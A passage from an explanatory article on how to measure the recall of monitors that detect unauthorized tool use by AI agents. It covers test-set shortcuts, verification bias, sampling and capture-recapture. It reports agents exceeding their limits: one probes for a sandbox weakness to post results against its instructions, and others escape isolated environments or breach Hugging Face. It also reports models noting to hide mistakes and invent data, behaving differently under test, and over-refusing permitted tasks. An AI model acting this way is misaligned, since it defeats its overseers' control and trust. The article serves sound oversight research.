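Dhuri's study put less pressure on the agents. Three agents worked on small programming tasks in which a forbidden shortcut was available: an old web address marked "do not use," an administrator's token lying in a file, an instruction from a stranger to send a token elsewhere, or an invented software package that a file recommended. Dhuri had planned to run every version of the experiment without the filter that blocks forbidden requests, but because of a script error, only one version ran entirely without it. In that version, the agents crossed a boundary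 in 4 of 60 runs. The runs differed somewhat from ordinary use because Dhuri had planted the temptations and turned off the agents' permission prompts. Crossings were still rare, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

Four cases are too few to measure a detector's recall well. If the detector caught three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 19% to 99%. Collecting 100 unauthorized cases would take about 1,500 runs at Dhuri's rate and just over 500 at SNARE's. If only one call in a thousand is unauthorized, as in the invented office, someone would have to label about 100,000 calls to find 100 unauthorized ones. Researchers who want a precise figure therefore have good reason to provoke agents, but the figure they get is for recall on provoked cases.

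### Shortcuts in the test data

A detector can also do well on a test set for reasons unrelated to permissions. The harmless cases may be shorter, come from a different source or cover different subjects. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, for instance, had mostly learned traces of how the data was produced.

Nawal and colleagues asked language models to open a web page and use it for a harmful purpose, and looked at the requests for which the model called its web tool. They then trained classifiers to distinguish those requests from harmless versions, which they made by replacing the harmful topic and action with neutral phrases and removing the specific details.

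They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. If $f$ is the classifier's score, $X^+$ a random positive case and $X^-$ a random negative one, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(f(X^+) > f(X^-)\big)$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, a classifier that used a model's internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99, and a far simpler one that only counted short sequences of characters in the request scored 0.97 to 0.98. The simpler classifier could separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones without using their meaning, because the harmless ones didn't contain the harmful topic.

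The researchers then had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on the same harmful topics, such as requests to fact-check a claim or explain how to protect people. A classifier that had never seen such cases in training flagged 91% to 100% of them, depending on the model it monitored, apparently because it had learned to recognize topics.

Retraining with the new cases solved most of this. At a 5% false-positive rate, both the activation-based classifier and the character counter caught 98.4% to 100% of the harmful requests. The character counter still worked well when topic no longer separated harmful requests from harmless ones, because the wording still showed what the user wanted to do. For example, "explain how to make it" contains different characters from "explain how to treat exposure to it."

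Nawal and colleagues don't claim that such a monitor is ready for use. All the requests follow fixed templates, and each classifier was trained for a single model. GPT-4o wrote the new harmless requests, so its style may have given the classifiers a new shortcut. More importantly for unauthorized tool use, the positive cases are harmful requests that led to a tool call, not calls that exceed a grant. The text of these requests shows that they are harmful, but the text of "Export the payroll table" doesn't show whether the export exceeds a grant. Recall near 100% on the harmful requests therefore gives little reason to expect the same on unauthorized payroll exports.

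A simple text classifier is a useful test of a benchmark. If it scores nearly as well as an elaborate detector, either the text contains the facts that determine whether a tool call is authorized, or the data contain a shortcut. The evaluator should find out which before concluding that the detector understands permissions.

### Four versions of the same task

One way to remove the most obvious shortcut is to vary how dangerous a task looks separately from whether it is permitted. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, do this with families of four tasks that share a topic, a set of tools and a similar workflow. An invented family about deleting customer records might look like this:

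| | Looks routine | Looks risky |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Delete a test record that the user created this morning | Permanently erase a customer's data, after the customer and the privacy officer have approved it |
| Forbidden | Tidy up old records, some of which turn out to be under a legal hold | Erase records to hide a fraud from auditors |

Suppose a detector flags everything that looks risky. On a test set with only the harmless test record and the fraud, it has perfect recall and no false alarms. On all four tasks, it catches the fraud but misses the legal hold, and it wrongly flags the approved erasure. Its recall and false-positive rate are then both 50%, which is no better than chance.

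The benchmark has 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks, and scores agents rather than detectors. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, a weakness that testing only forbidden tasks would have missed.

A low completion rate may also mean that an agent isn't capable of the task, and comparisons within the benchmark can help show whether it is. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed 4.6% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, but it handled hardly any of the other tasks correctly either. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1%, while an uncensored version, without the usual refusals, completed 90.2%, so most of the standard model's failures were probably due to caution. But the uncensored version behaved safely on only 66.4% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the standard model.

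The labels in AgentBoundary appear fairly sound. Human annotators confirmed the intended contrast between the risky-looking permitted task and the routine-looking forbidden one in 98.0% of 2,787 families. The scoring of the runs is harder to assess. Human and automatic risk scores were within one point in 96.7% of comparisons, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 passes while a score of 1 fails, so two judges can count as agreeing when one passed the run and the other failed it. A language model also simulates the tools, so the agents act on plausible results rather than results from a real database.

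The four tasks in a family have different instructions, so a classifier might still find telltale wording. Running a character counter on the permitted and forbidden tasks would be a quick check. The forbidden tasks are also harmful by design, while many unauthorized calls would be harmless if someone else had asked for them. To test a detector on the payroll export, a benchmark would also need matched safe and unauthorized cases, in which the manager and the contractor use the same words and only the record of permissions differs.

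## How can recall be estimated in live use, where the misses are unseen?

Benchmark builders can count what a detector misses because they decide beforehand which cases are unauthorized. An office that runs agents every day doesn't have those labels. Suppose, as before, that agents make a million tool calls, 1,000 of them unauthorized, and that a detector with 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate checks every call. It flags 4,826. Reviewers read those and find that 830 were unauthorized, so the office knows the detector's precision is 17%. The other 170 unauthorized calls are among the 995,174 that nobody read, so the office can't count them or calculate recall.

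A recall estimate based only on confirmed cases will be too high, because reviewers check mainly flagged cases and so most misses stay uncounted. This error is called verification bias. The term comes from medicine, where doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans look suspicious and so rarely learn about the tumors that the scans missed.

Let $C$ be the number of unauthorized calls that the detector caught and $M$ the number it missed. If reviewers check a share $v_1$ of flagged calls and a share $v_0$ of the rest, the recall they see is on average about

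$$R_{\text{seen}} = \frac{v_1 C}{v_1 C + v_0 M}$$

If $v_0 = 0$, measured recall is 100%, however bad the detector is. If reviewers check every flagged call and a random 1% of the others, they find 830 catches and on average 1.7 misses, so measured recall is about 99.8%. Dividing 1.7 by 0.01 corrects for the sampling and recovers the 170 misses. This correction isn't possible when misses are found through complaints or outages, because $v_0$ is then unknown.

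*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviewed each session of OpenAI's own coding agents within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. It raised no alerts of the highest severity in real conversations, but it could have missed serious cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure the false-negative rate on real traffic with confidence.

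People at OpenAI saw only the sessions that the monitor flagged as problematic, and the company defended this as a way to limit human reading of employees' conversations. That benefit is real, but the practice also keeps $v_0$ at or near zero. An organization that wants to know its recall has to let someone read some of the sessions that the monitor did not flag.

### What a sample of flagged sessions can tell

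Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. In this sample, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

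To see what these percentages depend on, let $h$ be the share of all sessions in one mode that contain such harm, $c$ the share of those harmful sessions that the pipeline flags, and $g$ the share of all sessions that it flags. Then

$$\text{harmful share of flagged sessions} = \frac{h\,c}{g}$$

Anthropic measured the whole fraction, but the safer mode is the one with the lower $h$, the share of all sessions that are harmful. Suppose $h$ is one in 1,000 in both modes, and the pipeline flags 60% of the harmful sessions in each. If it flags 0.95% of all manual sessions and 2.5% of all auto-mode sessions, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally safe.

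Flagging could differ in this way because auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, so each session may give the pipeline more to flag. The true gap could also be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline checked in each mode or how many it flagged. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7, but every level used the same flagged sessions, so any difference in flagging would affect them all.

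If the grading is sound, the comparison shows that serious unrequested harm occurred in both modes, and Anthropic can learn from the examples. But it doesn't establish the company's conclusion that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode would test that conclusion much better.

### How precise a small sample can be

Even with no selection at all, a handful of cases gives only a rough estimate. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions, or about nine misses. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit such a count reasonably well, and it behaves sensibly when the count is small or even zero. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, it is

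$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 9/52 = 0.173$ and $n = 52$, this gives

$$\frac{0.173 + 0.037 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.00275 + 0.00036}}{1.074} = \frac{0.210 \pm 0.109}{1.074}$$

The interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier's recall on actions like these could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

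Anthropic's figures are probably averages over several runs, but this doesn't narrow the interval, because repeated runs reduce the randomness in the classifier's answers without adding cases. Treating the results of ten runs as 520 independent cases would shrink the interval to between 14% and 20%, which is far too narrow.

Benchmarks with thousands of cases can have the same problem once they are divided into categories. The synthetic training set built for *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,994 records of several agents working together, divided by type of failure. The category closest to unauthorized tool use, "Acting without adequate approval", has 148 records, of which 68 are unsafe. If a detector caught 56 of those 68, its recall would be 82%, with an interval from 72% to 90%. That interval may be too narrow, because the researchers generated about two multi-agent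 records from each of their 1,000 original cases, and some of the 68 may be closely related.

A test needs roughly 220 unauthorized cases to estimate a recall of about 83% to within five percentage points either way, and about 1,350 to estimate it to within two.

### Reading the calls that nobody flagged

The direct way to correct verification bias is to check a random sample of unflagged calls, but unauthorized calls are so rare that the sample has to be very large.

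Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of the 995,174 unflagged calls and find nothing wrong. If the true share of misses among unflagged calls is $m$, a sample of $n$ calls comes back clean with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $m$ that a clean sample leaves plausible:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 calls, $m$ can be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 misses. Since the detector caught 830, its recall could be as low as

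$$\frac{830}{830 + 995} \approx 45\%$$

In this example the detector missed 170 calls, so a sample of 3,000 contains half a miss on average and no misses 60% of the time. With no misses in the sample, estimated recall is 100%. One miss represents 332 missed calls and lowers the estimate to 71%, and two lower it to 56%. None of these estimates is close to the true recall of 83%.

Reviewers would have to check about 146,000 unflagged calls to find 25 misses, and even then the interval for recall would run from roughly 77% to 88%. At the 0.5% labeling error rate used earlier, they would also wrongly mark about 15 of the 3,000 calls as unauthorized. Extrapolating from that sample to all unflagged calls would turn those 15 errors into some 5,000 misses that never happened, so someone has to recheck every suspected miss.

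Lawyers use the same method when software helps them select documents to hand over in a lawsuit. They sample the documents the software rejected, and the share that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate. A sample of 3,000 is much more informative there, because relevant documents are far more common than unauthorized calls. If 5% of a million documents are relevant and the software finds 83% of them, the sample should contain around 27 of the missed ones. A low elusion rate can still mislead when the items sought are rare. In the example of the million tool calls, the elusion rate is only 0.017%, even though the detector missed one unauthorized call in six.

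A model can read far more of the unflagged material than people can. OpenAI introduced a version of this in the expanded monitoring system it described on 29 October 2026. Small classifiers called activation probes first examine patterns in the agent model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a language model then reviews the activity the probes flag, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.

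Since the sample is random, each case found in it represents 20. If the later layers confirmed ten, the probes would have missed about 200, with an interval from roughly 100 to 370. Sampling solves the problem of size, but the estimate leaves out any case that both the probes and the reviewing model miss. The sample also excludes the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. Measuring recall there would require a sample of what the reviewing model clears. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation methods, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

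No sample can include activity that the monitor never received. In March 2026, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its coding agents' traffic at under 0.1%, mainly in custom or local setups. For ten million trajectories, 0.1% is 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts. Unusual setups may also be riskier than average. Diario TI notes that the July attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

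### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewers can save effort by checking more of the calls that are likely to be misses, as long as they correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged calls into groups and sample each group separately. If group $j$ has $N_j$ calls, and reviewers check $n_j$ of them and find $m_j$ misses, then

$$\hat M = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{n_j}\, m_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R = \frac{C}{C + \hat M}$$

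The two stages of Anthropic's classifier provide a natural way to divide the calls. The slow stage cancels most of the fast stage's alarms, including some correct ones, so the canceled alarms should contain more misses than the calls the fast stage passed. The table applies the error rates Anthropic published in March to the million calls, assuming that every call reaches the classifier.

| Group | Calls | Unauthorized | Frequency |
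|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by both stages | 4,826 | 830 | 1 in 6 |
| Flagged by the fast stage, cleared by the slow one | 81,023 | 104 | 1 in 779 |
| Passed by the fast stage | 914,151 | 66 | 1 in 13,851 |

About 60% of the misses are in the middle group, which contains only 8% of the calls. Suppose reviewers check 1,500 calls from that group and find two misses, then check 1,500 from the last group and find none. They would estimate 2 × 81,023 / 1,500, or 108, misses in total, which gives a recall of 88%. But finding no misses in 1,500 calls is also consistent with as many as 1,800 misses in the last group, in which case recall would be about 30%.

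That lower limit is worse than the 45% from a simple random sample, because fewer of the reviews went to the largest group. The usual rule for dividing the work is to make $n_j$ proportional to

$$N_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

where $p_j$ is the expected share of misses in group $j$. Here the rule assigns 73% of the reviews to the calls that the fast stage passed, even though misses are much rarer there. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 237 with simple random sampling to 195. That is worth having, since simple sampling would need half as many reviews again to match it, but 195 is still more than the 170 misses that the reviewers are trying to count.

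Many detectors give each call a score, and reviewers can use it to vary the chance of selection smoothly. If call $i$ has a chance $\omega_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 when the call turns out to be unauthorized and 0 otherwise, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\omega_i}$$

A miss that had a 20% chance of selection counts as five, and one that had a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as every unflagged call has some chance of selection. An office that samples only calls just below the threshold can't estimate how many misses are among the lower-scoring calls.

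The method saves the most work when misses have high scores, which they may not for unauthorized tool use. If a classifier treats "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, it may give the call a very low score. The contractor's payroll export gets the same score as the manager's. Suppose reviewers have already estimated 120 misses from high-scoring calls, for a recall of 87%, and then find one miss that had a 0.1% chance of selection. That miss counts as 1,000, so the estimate rises to 1,120 misses and recall falls to 43%. The estimator is correct on average only if reviewers keep such a call, though they will be tempted to dismiss it as an outlier.

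A second detector that uses different information would give more useful scores for choosing calls. For example, a list of exports by people who don't normally export that table would include the contractor's, even though the text classifier rates both requests as routine.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate unseen misses when two detectors check the same calls. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ unauthorized calls, with $b$ found by both, the estimated total is

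$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}$$

and the estimated recall of the first detector is $b / n_2$, the share of the second detector's finds that it also caught. Nobody has to read any calls that both detectors passed. The method assumes, though, that the detectors' catches are independent: a call that one detector catches must be neither more nor less likely to be caught by the other.

Anthropic's study with paid testers makes it possible to check that assumption, because every one of the 1,053 swapped-in commands was dangerous and the true total is therefore available. Auto mode blocked 937, the testers refused 143, and 137 commands were in both groups. Capture-recapture gives

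$$\hat N = \frac{937 \times 143}{137} \approx 978 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R = \frac{137}{143} \approx 96\%$$

Auto mode's true recall was 937 of 1,053, or 89%. Auto mode and the testers together stopped 943 commands, so the method implies that 35 escaped both, but 110 actually did. Chance doesn't easily explain the error, since the 95% interval around 137 of 143 (91% to 98%) excludes the true 89%.

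The estimate fell short because people and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. They had 137 catches in common, but would have had about 127 if their catches had been independent. Those ten extra matches made the estimate 75 dangerous commands too low.

Session length alone can't explain the overlap. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but auto mode's block rate stayed flat, and session length could link the two detectors' catches only if both rates changed with it. More likely, some commands looked more dangerous than others to both the testers and the model.

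Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out every action that nobody noticed, so the 17% miss rate may be too low. In the tester study, a test set of only the commands that people refused would have shown a recall of 96%, when the true recall was 89%. It is impossible to tell how much too low the 17% is, because employees who know their own projects notice different things from paid testers in an unfamiliar one.

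OpenAI's March report contained an informal version of the same comparison. The company stated that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had found others that might have gone unnoticed. In the formula, $b$ equals $n_2$, so estimated recall is 100% and no cases remain unseen. Few people would believe that literally, and OpenAI didn't claim it. Employees probably report the cases that are easiest to see. IT Brief UK gives no number of reports, which also matters: when a monitor catches all $n$ cases in a sample, the lower end of the Wilson interval is

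$$\frac{n}{n + z^2}$$

or 44% for three reports, 72% for ten and 89% for thirty.

Detectors that read the same text can also miss the same calls. If a share $s$ of unauthorized calls looks harmless to both detectors, those calls appear on neither list, and capture-recapture estimates recall only for the rest. True recall is then the estimate multiplied by $1 - s$. With $s$ at 30%, an estimate of 96% would mean a true recall of 67%.

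With a third detector, statisticians can model the links between each pair, but they still have to assume something about the cases that all three miss. It helps more to choose detectors that work from different evidence, such as a text classifier and a check of each export against the staff directory. Detectors' catches usually overlap more than they would if the detectors were independent, so a capture-recapture figure probably overestimates recall.

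### Planting cases

An office can mix 100 constructed cases of unauthorized tool use into the day's traffic and count how many the detector catches. Because the office created these cases, it knows the denominator for recall without guessing, and it can repeat the test every month. The test doesn't require anything dangerous to happen. In the tester study, for example, the swapped-in commands never ran.

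Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with planted cases of this kind, using separate sets of synthetic attacks for broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Such a test can estimate the miss rate precisely. For example, 70 misses in 1,000 planted attacks would give a confidence interval of 5.6% to 8.8%. But, as Anthropic cautioned, that precision applies only to the planted attacks.

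Planted cases are most useful for measuring recall on one kind of violation at a time. The system's overall recall also depends on how common each kind is, and those frequencies have to be estimated from live data.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. According to IT Brief UK, the company's March monitor scored perfectly, but OpenAI said the test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

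A planted case should also go through the whole process, up to the person who must act on it. OpenAI's October system has several layers after the probes: the reviewing model, an investigating agent that can read more of the record and run code, and, for sensitive work, an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs. If each of four layers forwarded 90% of the true cases it received, only about 66% would reach a person, but a company that measured only the first layer would report 90% recall.

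Testers can plant an opportunity, such as a forbidden login token, and wait for a live agent to take it, instead of inserting a finished transcript. The agent may notice that the situation is artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. Those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. The violations an agent commits in a staged situation may therefore differ from its ordinary ones, and a detector's recall on them may differ too.

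### Replaying known incidents

Past incidents are more realistic than invented ones because an agent actually caused them. After an incident, a company can improve its detector and rerun the same situation to see whether the new version would have caught it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test from July, involving an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't captured. In one case it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session for the user to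 examine.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It gives no counts, so outsiders can't calculate recall.

The list of misses also depends on what OpenAI means by low severity. In one low-severity case, the model connected to other machines under its owner's name without good reason, and tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. These cases did little damage partly by luck. Failed attempts count too, so a detector that did not flag the attempts to reach other employees' machines should be counted as missing them.

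Another difficulty with reruns, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, is that the model may not attempt the same action again, because it behaves somewhat randomly and the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose OpenAI recreated 20 incidents and the model misbehaved in 12. If the monitor flagged nothing in the other eight, it missed nothing there, so recall must be calculated over the 12 alone. The model may also have repeated the easier violations more readily than the harder ones.

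In October, OpenAI instead replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its current monitors running, so the agents' actions were fixed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real attack. That is a considerable improvement on July, when the monitors weren't running there.

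The replay is one success in one attempt, which gives a Wilson interval for recall of 21% to 100%. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the replay tests the system on a case its designers had studied closely. Apollo's attacks on Anthropic's classifier included a set that Anthropic had never received, and a replay can't easily provide that kind of unseen test. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

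A live case from September is better evidence that the alarm works in practice. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the public learned of this escape because the monitors caught it. A missed escape would not appear in such an account, so recall can't be calculated from these successes, however many there are.

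OpenAI gave a similar warning about six further incidents that it disclosed in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the company cautioned that they are examples and don't measure how often its models misbehave. It did give a rate for one of them, in which instances of GPT-5.6 Sol in training wrote notes telling their later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found this pattern in roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries.

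Once investigators can recognize a pattern, they can search all the stored records for it, including those no monitor flagged, and count how many of the cases the monitor caught at the time. If the search is thorough, this gives recall for that pattern with little verification bias. The method can't measure recall for patterns nobody has recognized yet. New searches also change old results, as when OpenAI's retrospective review found the Medicare breach weeks after it happened. An organization that publishes a recall figure for live use should therefore give the date of its last search and recalculate the figure after each new one.
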